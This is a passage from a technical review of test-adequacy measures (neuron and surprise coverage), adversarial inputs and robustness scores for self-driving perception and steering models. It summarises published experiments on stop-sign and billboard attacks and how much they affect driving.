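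Both tools searched for errors and coverage at the same time, so it is hard to tell what coverage contributed. Li and colleagues made this objection in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). In their preliminary experiments, adversarial inputs turned up throughout the finely divided space that the coverage measures define, while natural inputs were sparse. They concluded that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial inputs.

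Kim, Feldt and Yoo started with the Udacity test frames and added batches of 700 images that DeepXplore had generated for DAVE-2. The table shows each coverage measure in per cent.

| Suite | Neuron | K-multisection | Boundary | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,614 test frames | 79.55 | 33.53 | 0.51 | 30 |
| + 700 with one black rectangle | 80.26 | 35.15 | 5.29 | 42 |
| + 700 with several rectangles | 80.45 | 35.91 | 5.32 | 42 |
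| + 700 with changed lighting | 83.14 | 37.94 | 6.60 | 76 |

The suite grows at every step, so the experiment lacks the control for size that Chen and colleagues later added. Size can hardly explain the last row, though, because 5,614 ordinary frames fill only 30% of the buckets, and 700 more wouldn't be expected to add 34 percentage points. Surprise coverage does seem to respond to changed lighting. The table can't show whether it responds to errors, because the images came from a tool that looks for disagreements, and there is no comparison group of altered images on which the model steers well.

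Their retraining experiment comes closer to a practical use. They sampled 100 altered images from each of four ranges of surprise, from narrow to wide, trained the model on each sample for five more passes and measured its performance on all the altered images. Across 23 combinations of model, alteration method and type of surprise, the widest range gave the best result in 13, compared with about six expected by chance. The largest relative gain was 77.5%, on handwritten digits, where accuracy was 15.6% with images from the narrowest range and still below 30% with images from the widest. The experiment included DAVE-2 but not Chauffeur, whose training they could not resume.

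### What happens when testers raise coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the advice that many tools had followed, which was to generate inputs that increase neuron coverage. They used eight models: four for handwritten digits, two for small photographs, and two for steering, namely DAVE-2 and a variant of it from the DeepXplore work. Each suite began as 100 natural images, which one of two standard attack algorithms then altered. They added a term to the attack that pushes coverage up. For one of the two algorithms, the task becomes to find the change δ to image x that minimises

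c · L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖ + w · Σₗ Dₗ(x + δ).

L is low when the model errs, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and Dₗ measures how unevenly activity is spread within layer l. The constant c sets the weight given to the attack. A larger w favours even activity, which switches on neurons that would otherwise stay off. Varying w and other settings produced 2,095 suites with over 200,000 images.

Harel-Canada and colleagues then correlated coverage with three qualities of a test suite: defect detection, naturalness and the balance of the model's outputs. Defect detection has 64 correlations, one for each combination of eight models, two attacks and four thresholds, and the other two qualities also have 64 results each. They call a correlation strong if it is 0.7 or higher.

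| Quality of the suite | Strong positive results | Negative results |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balance of outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong positive results for defect detection came from the same digit classifier. For the two steering models, the correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.30. One attack produced no usable correlation for the DAVE-2 variant, perhaps because its success rate was the same in every suite, which would make a correlation impossible to compute.

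"Defect detection" here means the share of altered images on which the attack succeeds. Harel-Canada and colleagues applied it to steering by dividing the angles into 25 intervals of two degrees each. An attack can therefore succeed by changing the output by much less than two degrees, if the change moves it into another interval. DeepTest's main setting tolerated errors of nearly 14 degrees for Chauffeur, so its oracle would have passed many of these "defects".

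The naturalness test excluded the digits and used two scores from research on image generators. The Inception Score is high when a separate network classifies each image clearly and the images are varied. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, is low when a set of images statistically resembles the originals. Suites with more coverage tended to have a higher FID, meaning their images were less natural. Two suites had similar coverage, 0.29 and 0.33, but their FIDs were 0.10 and 2.96.

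For balance, they used an evenness score from ecology,

E = −Σ pₖ · log pₖ / log C,

where pₖ is the share of inputs that the model assigns to class k and C is the number of classes. It equals 1 when all classes are equally common and 0 when the model gives the same answer every time. In one experiment they took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise coverage. The model then read 45% of them as eights. Eights activate more neurons than other digits at most thresholds, so turning other digits into eights was an easy way to increase the score. A steering model could have a similar bias if, for instance, sharp bends activate more neurons than straight roads.

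The negative correlations with defect detection need careful interpretation because the added term competes with the attack. The attack succeeded on an average of 65% of images when w was 0, 53% when it was 1, and 35% when it was 100,000. An algorithm with two aims will usually do worse on each, which would lower the success rate of high-coverage suites even if coverage had nothing to do with faults. The experiment is good evidence against maximising coverage when generating tests, but weaker evidence about suites collected on the road, where nobody had to give up errors to gain coverage.

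The existing tools did no better. When Harel-Canada and colleagues ran them, DeepXplore's suites showed no strong positive correlation between coverage and any of the three qualities, and DeepTest's showed only one, for balance at a single threshold. Many of the driving frames from both tools had turned completely white but kept their original steering labels, even though no driver could tell from a white frame how to steer. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective, though they don't call it useless.

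### Suites of equal size

Chen and colleagues addressed the question more directly by comparing coverage with errors across their equal-sized random mixtures of natural and altered inputs, without trying to raise coverage. For the Udacity frames, one alteration blocks random parts of the image, as dirt on a camera might, and the other changes the light intensity at random.

The table gives Spearman correlations between each coverage measure and the share of errors in suites of 1,000 frames.

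| Model and suite | Neuron | K-multisection | Strong activation | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, blocked frames | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| DAVE-2, changed lighting | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.65 | 0.95 |
| DAVE-2, natural frames only | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Chauffeur, blocked frames | 0.28 | −0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Chauffeur, changed lighting | −0.06 | −0.96 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Chauffeur, natural frames only | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

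Neuron coverage is a poor guide to which test suites contain more errors. With changed lighting, the DAVE-2 suites that contained more errors had lower coverage, and the relationship was strong. A tester who used coverage to choose between two of these suites would usually have picked the wrong one. Whether the correlation is positive or negative also depends on how the images are altered. A plausible reason is that very dark or overexposed frames contain less detail and activate fewer neurons, while black rectangles add edges, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

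The finer measures are no more consistent. For Chauffeur, k-multisection coverage fell almost in step with the rise in errors, perhaps because altered frames push neurons outside their training range and leave fewer frames to fill the sections within it. Chen and colleagues examined 29 combinations of model and alteration across nine pairs of model and dataset. K-multisection coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation with the share of altered inputs in one combination and a negative correlation in 13. Strong activation coverage did best among the measures that count neurons or their sections, with at least a moderate positive correlation in five combinations. In a small extra experiment, a more elaborate measure that tracks how pairs of neurons in adjacent layers change together had a correlation of −0.54.

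Surprise coverage looks far better: it was moderately to very strongly correlated with the share of altered inputs for five of the nine pairs, including both steering models. It did poorly on the larger photo collections, where the classifiers are less accurate. The method compares each image with training images of the predicted class, so when the prediction is wrong, it compares the image with images of the wrong class.

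### Why the correlation vanishes on natural frames

On natural frames alone, surprise coverage correlated with errors at 0.07 for DAVE-2 and 0.01 for Chauffeur, neither statistically significant. Across the study, 45 of the 61 correlations on natural inputs were not significant, 13 were weakly positive and three were negative. Chen and colleagues attributed this to the scarcity of natural errors, which left the suites too similar.

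This is convincing for Chauffeur. Its reported accuracy is 99.94%, which assumes some tolerance on the steering angle, so the model is wrong on about three of the 5,614 test frames. A typical suite of 1,000 frames contains one of these or none, which is too few for any proxy to show a correlation.

DAVE-2 is a different case, because its accuracy of 90.34% means about 540 failing frames. Random suites of 1,000 frames would contain about 97 errors on average, and nearly all would have between 70 and 125. That range is still narrow, because large random samples from one pool resemble each other however many errors the pool contains. Two large photo classifiers in the study erred on about a third of natural images, and surprise coverage correlated with their errors at −0.07 and −0.21.

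The test on natural frames was therefore weak, and it neither supports nor refutes surprise coverage. Someone could run a better test with the same data by building DAVE-2 suites of equal size from natural frames, varying the number of failing frames from 0 to 500, and checking whether surprise coverage ranks the suites correctly.

### Errors or alterations

The high correlations in the mixed suites can also be explained by surprise detecting the alterations rather than the errors, because the two nearly coincide in these suites. With changed lighting, surprise coverage for DAVE-2 correlated at 0.96 with the share of altered frames and at 0.95 with the share of errors. A detector that recognised odd lighting but had no information about steering would have produced similar figures.

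Surprise seems to work as such a detector. Kim, Feldt and Yoo trained simple classifiers to separate natural from adversarial images by their surprise values. They measured success with the area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. For images of digits, the area reached 100% with some attacks and layers.

Chen and colleagues normally set the upper bound U to the largest surprise value among all test inputs, so that no image was excluded. On four image classifiers, they also tried a lower U that excluded the top 10% of values. For the digit classifier, the correlation with the share of altered inputs fell from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08, depending on the attack. For ResNet20, it fell from between 0.54 and 0.71 to about −0.85. The most surprising images were probably mostly altered ones, so the lower U would have excluded the most images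 from the suites with the most altered inputs. If so, the original correlation depended on a minority of extreme images.

They didn't repeat this check on the steering models, but there is no agreed way to set the bound for those either. Kim, Feldt and Yoo set it by hand, to 150 for DAVE-2 and 5 for Chauffeur. They also computed surprise for DAVE-2 from an early convolutional layer, while Chen and colleagues used the last hidden layer, so two reports of surprise coverage for DAVE-2 could measure quite different quantities.

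Surprise can still help a tester with a million unlabelled frames decide which to look at first, since unfamiliar lighting is a real hazard for a steering model. But a camera fault that the model handles well would also score high, and a common situation in which the model always steers badly might score low. For example, if the training drives included many tight left bends with bad labels, the model could learn to steer badly on those bends, but they would be unsurprising.

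### Coverage by layer

Later researchers have tried to repair coverage by looking at whole layers. Yuan and colleagues proposed neural coverage, or NLC, in 2023. It uses the variance of each neuron's activation over the suite and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far two neurons vary together. For a layer l with m neurons,

NLCₗ = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|,

and the score for the network is the sum over its layers. This needs no threshold, and it takes account of the fact that neurons work together.

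*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that the score can fall when a tester adds inputs. Suppose two images give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Adding two images with activations of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger suite tests everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues addressed this by updating the score only when it rises, but the score then depends on the order of the images. The same four images score 100 if the extreme pair comes first and 62.5 if it comes last. When Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled the test images of two photo collections 20 times, the lowest score for a model was up to 10.42% below its highest.

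They also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total for every model they tested, so the sum depends little on the other layers. Two of the critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had designed a competing measure called surprise adequacy, but their arithmetic is easy to check.

The dispute over how Yuan and colleagues tested NLC matters more for effectiveness. They made 1,000 altered images that the model still classified correctly, and argued that a good measure should give these a lower score than the 10,000 ordinary test images. Only NLC did, and they took the other measures' failure as a sign that those measures respond to the alteration itself, as surprise is also suspected of doing.

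Kim, Humbatova and colleagues reply that such images aren't a weak test, because they lie closer to the point where the model's output would change. They planted faults in 101 copies of a classifier, and an altered test set exposed 46 of them, against 44 for the ordinary set. The difference is small, and they seem to have altered the whole test set rather than just 1,000 images, so the result doesn't settle the original comparison.

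Their more general argument is that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different things. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a crash covers less code than a large suite in which everything passes. Similarly, a suite full of badly lit frames might have low coverage because it leaves out ordinary driving. The −0.86 that Chen and colleagues found for DAVE-2 may therefore not count against neuron coverage, since those suites may really have been narrower. But coverage was attractive because it was supposed to predict which of two suites would reveal more faults, and a tester can't use it that way if it measures only breadth.

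### Where the question stands

Retraining experiments have also shown no clear benefit. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yan and colleagues generated tests with DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool, and retrained models on them. Model quality did not rise with coverage, and DeepHunter was less effective than a standard attack that ignores coverage.

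*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers published since 2017. Testers now use coverage to generate inputs and to choose which unlabelled images to label, as well as to judge finished suites. According to Guo and colleagues, generating inputs this way assumes that greater coverage correlates with a greater chance of finding errors. But they still list the link between coverage of a network's internal structure and the aims of testing as an open challenge.

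Kim, Humbatova and colleagues suggest comparing measures on nested suites, where each suite contains the one before, so that it is clear which is stronger. But the stronger suite would then always be the larger one, which is the problem that Chen and colleagues removed. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues also propose comparing measures on many kinds of fault. This would address a gap in nearly all the evidence so far, because researchers have studied coverage mainly with adversarial inputs and have hardly looked at errors on unaltered ones.

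## Adversarial inputs as stand-ins for faults

Much of the evidence on coverage comes from suites in which researchers mixed altered images with natural ones and counted the errors. How far that evidence applies to driving depends on how they altered the images and whether the resulting errors resemble those a car would make on the road.

### What makes an input adversarial

In the strict sense, an adversarial input is the result of a search. The attacker starts with an image x that the model handles correctly and looks for the change δ that does the most damage within a size limit ε:

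maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here f is the model, y the right output and L the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse, such as the squared steering error. The subscript p sets how size is measured. With p = ∞, no pixel value may change by more than ε. With p = 2, the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describe the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

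x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change to each pixel within ε.

A hypothetical steering model shows why tiny changes to an image can have large effects. The model multiplies each of 40,000 pixel values (from 0 to 1) by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by 40,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.4, which is 10 degrees if an output of 1 means 25 degrees. If the shifts have random directions, their effects mostly cancel out, and the typical change is 0.002, or 0.05 degrees. Real networks are more complex, but many small coordinated changes can add up in a similar way.

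Physical attacks alter an object, for example with a sticker on a stop sign or a pattern on a billboard, because an attacker at the roadside can't edit the image's pixels. The attacker can change colours freely, but only within a limited area, and the pattern has to work from many distances and angles. People can usually see the pattern but would still recognise the stop sign.

Some researchers use "adversarial" more loosely. Yan and Yin's table of attack methods includes ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with ordinary corruptions. Chen and colleagues applied the word to Udacity frames with randomly chosen rectangles or lighting changes, without searching for changes that caused errors. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) separates attacks from tests in bad weather, which it classes as functional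 testing. The distinction affects what an error rate means. A 5% failure rate on randomly blocked frames estimates how often such blockages make the model fail, whereas a successful search shows only that a damaging change exists.

### Test cases and yardsticks

Testers add adversarial inputs to a suite to find out whether the model fails on them. Researchers also use these inputs to evaluate adequacy measures. Chen and colleagues, for example, compared coverage with the share of errors in mixed suites.

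The yardstick has to meet a higher standard. An engineer who finds an absurd image among the failures can throw it out, but a correlation over 500 suites counts that image like any other. The argument for using adversarial inputs as a yardstick goes roughly like this:

1. Each successful adversarial input reveals a fault in the model.
2. These faults resemble the ones that cars meet on the road.
3. A suite with more successful adversarial inputs therefore reveals more of the faults that matter.
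4. So a measure that rises with the share of adversarial inputs tracks effectiveness.

### Does each success reveal a fault?

For very small changes there is a good case that it does. No driver would steer differently because a few thousand pixels became slightly brighter, so a model that does must be relying on something irrelevant. There is also a remedy, adversarial training, which looks for the network parameters θ that minimise

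average over the training data of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

In practice, the network trains on each image with the worst change that an attack can find. If a fault is whatever makes a group of failures respond to the same remedy, then these failures share a fault.

By the same definition, though, a thousand adversarial frames may reveal only one fault, a general sensitivity to small changes, if one round of adversarial training fixes the errors on most of them. A metric based on the share of errors would still count every frame toward the suite's score.

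Sometimes the network has no obvious defect. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected false lane lines onto a track, and their small vehicle followed them. They point out that the model worked correctly on what it was shown. A human driver might have followed the lines too. The defect, if there is one, is that nothing else in the vehicle checked the lines against a map or another sensor.

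### Do the faults resemble those on the road?

Autonomous cars sometimes react to harmless things in view. In *DeepManeuver*, Von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum (2023) mention failures set off by Burger King signs, lit-up emergency vehicles and the full moon. A billboard that makes a steering model turn causes at least a similar failure, because in each case something beside or above the road changes the driving when it shouldn't.

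Pixel-level changes are much harder to connect with real driving. In the invented steering model, random noise had one two-hundredth of the effect of a coordinated change of the same size, so a noisy camera would almost never produce the coordinated change by accident. An attacker could insert it only with access to the software between the camera and the network. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of attacks on driving systems, excluded studies that altered digital images without showing that the change was feasible in driving. The excluded work included DeepXplore and DeepTest, the two tools behind much of the early evidence for neuron coverage. The exclusion is fair for changes that only software can make, but it seems harsh on DeepTest, whose fog and rain at least imitate weather.

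### Can adversarial inputs tell suites apart?

The share of errors is a useful measure only if better suites score higher. Shen and colleagues describe today's AI algorithms as generally vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which is a serious problem for this measure. Suppose one suite has 1,000 frames of straight motorway at noon, and another also covers low sun and tight bends. If an attack succeeds on 98% of frames whatever they show, both suites score 98% once every frame has been attacked, and a tester can't tell from the scores that the second suite covers more conditions.

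Researchers avoid identical scores by putting more altered frames into some suites than into others. But then the ranking mostly reflects the proportions they chose, which may be why surprise coverage did well on mixed suites but not on natural frames.

One argument for using adversarial inputs is that they easily supply the variation that suites of natural frames often lack. Researchers could also weaken the attack until it succeeds only on frames where the model is already close to an error, so that the success rate would depend on what a suite contains. They would still have to choose the attack strength ε and show that the frames that are easiest to attack are also the ones the model gets wrong without an attacker.

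### From missed frames to missed stops

An error also has to affect the driving before it matters on the road. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define a model-level attack as one that makes the model itself fail, for instance by misclassifying an object. A system-level attack manipulates the surroundings so that the whole vehicle breaks a functional or safety requirement. Their search for system-level attacks returned 9,748 papers, most of them presumably irrelevant, and they kept 21.

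As of 2022, 74.6% of the 63 attacks and defences that Shen and colleagues counted had been evaluated only on a component, such as an object detector, and 25.4% on the driving system. For camera-based object detection, the most studied component, the system-level share was 7.4%. By contrast, reviews had found system-level tests in 100% of attack studies in drone security and 94% of those in speech recognition. One likely reason for the difference is that a suitable test vehicle can cost $250,000.

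A driving system can tolerate many component errors because its tracker links detections across frames and deletes an object only after R consecutive misses. If the detector misses the object independently with probability p in each frame, the probability that it misses the object in R given consecutive frames is pᴿ.

| Frames missed | 6 misses in a row | 40 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | practically 0% |
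| 90% | 53% | 1.5% |
| 98% | 89% | 45% |

Both values of R are among the tracker settings used in driving research. The tracker would usually keep tracking the stop sign even if an attack succeeded in half of all frames. Real misses tend to cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so long runs of misses should be more common than the table suggests.

Shen and colleagues tested three stop-sign attacks in a simulator, at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph and in varied light and weather. Two of the attacks never made the car run the sign. The third, which hid the sign in over 90% of frames within 10 metres, succeeded only at 10 mph. At higher speeds, the tracker still retained the sign from earlier detections.

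Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) examined the gap in more detail in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They printed full-size stop signs carrying earlier attacks and filmed them from a driver's position, 4 to 45 metres away. They ran four object detectors on the video and recorded how often each missed the sign in each distance range. In a simulator, they then dropped detections at random at those rates and let a complete driving system with a tracker, a planner and controllers respond. Over five pairs of attack and detector, the average success rate was about 45% and the highest was 71.2%. None of the five pairs caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

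This is partly because of how the success rates are calculated. The 71.2% is the success rate of an attack called RP2 on the detector YOLO v2, averaged over nine distance ranges. The detector found neither the altered nor the unaltered sign in the five ranges beyond 20 metres, yet its failures to find the altered sign count as successes for the attack. An unaltered stop sign would score 66.4% by the same calculation.

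### What changed when the attack modelled the car

A missed detection matters only while the car can still stop, and even then the detector may recover in time. If it loses a stop sign at 40 metres and finds it again at 25, a car travelling at 30 mph, with a braking distance of about 15 metres, still has time to react. Wang and colleagues therefore redesigned the attacks for the range of distances from where the detector can first detect the sign to where braking becomes too late. They also adjusted for the fact that an approaching car records many more frames in which the sign is small than frames in which it is large.

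| Attack and detector | Missed, all distances | Missed, critical distances | Violations at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2, original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% |
| RP2 on YOLO v2, redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v3, original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLO v3, redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLO v5, original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLO v5, redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 0% |

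The original RP2 and the redesigned attack on YOLO v3 had nearly the same success rate over all distances, 71.2% and 70.4%, but their violation rates were 0% and 40%. The success rate within the critical distances distinguishes the two attacks much better. Violations also depended on speed. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 caused no violations at 25 mph without a further adjustment, but at 35 mph the car ran the sign every time.

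The redesign raised the violation rate by an average of about 70 percentage points across six combinations of attack and speed. This average excludes combinations in which the car ran even an unaltered sign. The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, where the reported violation rate with unaltered signs was zero at all three speeds. Each combination had only ten runs.

The original attacks were sometimes effective. With gentler braking and a tracker that deleted objects after five misses, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 50% of runs at 35 mph. An earlier attack that prints a pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and the redesign raised this to 82%. The finding that earlier attacks had no effect therefore applies only to certain stop-sign attacks under certain settings.

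### The same billboard on different roads

Steering models have no tracker, but the car's movement can weaken an attack in another way. DeepBillboard, an earlier tool, records images from a normal drive past a billboard and then designs a pattern that changes the steering angle across all of them. Once the pattern starts to work, the car leaves its original path, and its camera no longer captures the images the pattern was designed for. Von Stein and colleagues built DeepManeuver to account for this. It updates the pattern after each simulated step, using the car's new position, while trying to preserve the effect on earlier steps.

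They tested both tools on a DAVE-2 model in a driving simulator, trying to force the car off the road to one side. For each road, direction and billboard resolution, they generated 50 billboards per tool and drove past each one ten times. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates across three resolutions.

| Road and forced direction | DeepBillboard | DeepManeuver |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, left | 0–0.6% | 21.0–30.4% |
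| Straight, right | 98.7–99.4% | 88.6–99.8% |
| Right-hand bend, left | 0.2–17.6% | 3.4–54.6% |
| Right-hand bend, right | 6.3–47.2% | 81.6–100% |
| Left-hand bend, left | 0–1.4% | 0–9.2% |
| Left-hand bend, right | 0–67.6% | 6.0–85.6% |

DeepManeuver's success rate was 20.7 percentage points higher on average. DeepBillboard's results show how little we can learn about a model from one figure. On the straight road, it caused 3 crashes in 1,500 runs when it tried to force the car left, but it succeeded almost every time when it tried to force the car right. DeepBillboard had reported an average steering error of 8.8 degrees, measured without letting the car act on the model's output. Von Stein and colleagues had to rebuild the tool because no runnable code was available, which may account for some of its poor results.

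Average steering error predicted crashes poorly in these tests. In one left-turn test on the straight road, DeepManeuver's average error was slightly to the right, yet 30.4% of runs ended off the road or in a crash. One set of DeepBillboard patterns had an average error to the left, as intended, but caused no crashes. Averaging hides a few large errors, which can do more to cause a crash than many small ones if they happen at the wrong moment.

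The difference between left and right turns also bears on whether adversarial faults resemble natural ones. The training data contained more right turns than left, and the training track had five right-hand bends and only one left-hand bend. Von Stein and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to right turns, which made them easier to trigger. If so, the attack worked best in the direction most common in the training data, whereas a tester looking for natural errors would probably start with the rare left-hand bends. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, and the billboard's position could also contribute. They expect all these attacks to be weaker against a better model, since theirs had just enough training to drive one track.

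### Commercial cars and small vehicles

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently misled one commercial car's perception system in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four commercial vehicle models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the attacks' original papers, although some attacks worked every time on a particular function.

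One reason appears to be that commercial systems remember a sign, once detected, until the car has passed it. To hide the sign, an attack must succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. To make the system report a sign that isn't there, one success is enough. If there are n such moments and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chances are

hiding a sign: pⁿ

inventing a sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

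With p = 0.5 and n = 10, the first is about 0.1% and the second about 99.9%. The same component-level score of 50% could therefore mean almost no danger or near-certain danger. When Wang and colleagues allowed for this memory, some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

However, memory may not explain all the failures on commercial cars. The attackers had no access to the cars' networks and designed the patterns on public models, so some patterns may never have fooled the commercial detector in even a single frame. A manufacturer testing its own network wouldn't have this limitation. The three studies of traffic signs (Shen's and the two led by Wang) come from overlapping teams, mostly at the University of California, Irvine, and independent replication would strengthen the case.

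The 2026 hardware tests by Nguyen and colleagues provide less evidence than might be expected from tests on physical vehicles. They ran attacks on small research vehicles moving at one to two metres per second and measured the change in steering, but did not count crashes or departures from the track. Their PGD attack altered the image in software after the camera captured it, and produced a steering deviation of 0.42. Projected lane lines, which a camera can see, produced a smaller deviation of 0.27.

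Computing the PGD attack on board cut the frame rate by 68.5%, but the delay probably wasn't the main cause of the PGD figure, because dropping frames alone cut the rate by more and hardly affected the steering. The attack's settings are a bigger concern. It started from a random change of up to 1 per pixel, in units where 1 is more than a fifth of the full brightness range, and then took ten steps of 0.01. Those steps could move a pixel by at most 0.1, so most of the change may have been random noise.

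### Reasons to keep adversarial inputs

Adversarial inputs can still be useful as test cases because some people will try to make cars fail. When they do, how rarely a situation arises by chance is a poor measure of its risk. *D4+* (2025) gives the example of an aggressive driver who discovers that cutting in abruptly makes a certain autonomous vehicle crash. Malicious drivers anywhere could then do the same to other vehicles. A test suite sampled from ordinary traffic might not include this manoeuvre, or might include it so rarely that it hardly affects the pass rate.

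Searching for the worst case also finds weaknesses that sampling would miss. For example, random noise would almost never reveal the invented steering model's sensitivity. The same applies to traffic. *DeepMF* (2024) reports that recorded driving contains few extreme scenarios and that methods that attack the vehicle generate challenging ones most efficiently.

A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, however, because a better attack may succeed. Shen and colleagues recall a 2017 paper in which researchers concluded that there was no need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection for autonomous vehicles. Researchers demonstrated successful physical attacks in two papers the following year. Similarly, the stop-sign attacks went from causing no violations to causing many once the attackers took braking distance into account.

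Testers should report adversarial tests separately from natural ones, count distinct weaknesses instead of altered images, and check whether the vehicle itself fails. The search also needs limits on what the attacker may do, because a simulated opponent that is free to swerve head-on into the car can cause a collision that no driving system could have avoided and that therefore reveals no fault in the car under test.

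## Robustness scores and what they say about a test suite

A robustness score measures how well a model maintains its performance under a specified change to its inputs. The change may be an adversarial attack or something more ordinary, such as noise, blur or fog. Researchers have also used these scores to judge test suites, although the scores measure models.

### Attacks, proofs and corruptions

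Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that a model still gets right after an attacker has altered each of them:

A(ε) = |{i : f(xᵢ + δᵢ) = yᵢ}| / n, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

Here yᵢ is the correct output for image xᵢ, and δᵢ is the change that the attack found within the size limit ε. For a steering model, the tester would replace the equality with a tolerance on the angle. Wang, Chen and colleagues make the attack part of the definition in *RobOT*, a framework for testing and retraining image classifiers. This is sensible because a stronger attack could lower the score. A(ε) is only an upper limit on the share of images that the model would get right under every change within ε.

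A certified radius comes with a proof. It is a distance r such that no change with ‖δ‖ ≤ r can make the output wrong. One way to obtain it uses the Lipschitz constant K, a limit on how fast the output can change:

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ K · ‖δ‖.

If the tester lets the output move by at most t, then the radius r is t/K. The invented steering model from earlier has 40,000 pixels and weights of 0.001 or −0.001, so K is 40,000 × 0.001 = 40 when image changes are measured by the largest change to any pixel. A tolerance of one degree, or 0.04 in the model's units, gives a radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. The proof covers every change that small, but it doesn't cover fog, which changes an image far more.

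The usual bound on a deep network's Lipschitz constant multiplies the constants of all its layers, and it quickly becomes too loose to be useful. Nine layers with a constant of 3 each give a bound of 3⁹ = 19,683, even if the real network is much less sensitive. CLEVER, another common score, estimates from samples how large a change to the input must be before it can alter the classification. It's often more informative, but it doesn't prove that smaller changes can't alter the classification.

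Corruption scores average performance over a fixed list of ordinary disturbances. With C corruptions at S strengths each, and P(c, s) the performance under corruption c at strength s,

mPC = Σ P(c, s) / (C · S) and rPC = mPC / P(clean).

*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) reports both scores for YOLOv3, an object detector that the researchers trained to find people in crowds. Its mean average precision, a standard detection score, was 43.45% on clean images and 25.32% on corrupted ones, so it kept about 58% of its performance.

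Neither number measures performance under corruptions outside the list, and the average can be high even if the detector misses almost everyone in one condition. The ratio can also make a weak model look more robust than a better one. A detector that falls from 40% to 30% keeps 75% of its performance, while one that falls from 80% to 56% keeps only 70%, even though the second performs better both with and without corruption.

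KITTI-C and nuScenes-C apply the same idea to 3D object detection by corrupting recordings from two public driving datasets. They corrupt lidar as well as camera data, which matters for a detector that combines the two, because it may still detect objects when the camera image is blurred if the lidar data is intact. Such benchmarks add conditions but no new places, so applying fifteen corruptions at five strengths to 1,000 frames would produce 75,000 frames of the same 1,000 scenes.

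### The same drop, a different suite

A robustness score depends on both the model and the perturbations used to test it. It doesn't identify which of the model's faults the test suite reveals, so the score alone can't measure the suite's effectiveness.

Suppose two steering models pass every clean frame. Model A has one fault, which shows up in fog. Model B has four, which show up in fog, rain, glare and dirt on the lens. We test both models on two suites. The fog suite has 1,000 frames with fog of varying density, and the mixed suite has 200 frames each of fog, rain, glare, dirt and blur.

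| | Fog suite | Mixed suite |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% pass, 1 of 1 faults found | 96% pass, 1 of 1 faults found |
| Model B | 80% pass, 1 of 4 faults found | 80% pass, 4 of 4 faults found |

A larger drop in robustness score doesn't identify the better test suite. Three of the cells show a drop of 20 percentage points. Two of them are for model B, where one suite misses three faults and the other misses none. The mixed suite lowers model A's score by only four points but finds every fault.

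### Does coverage go with robustness?

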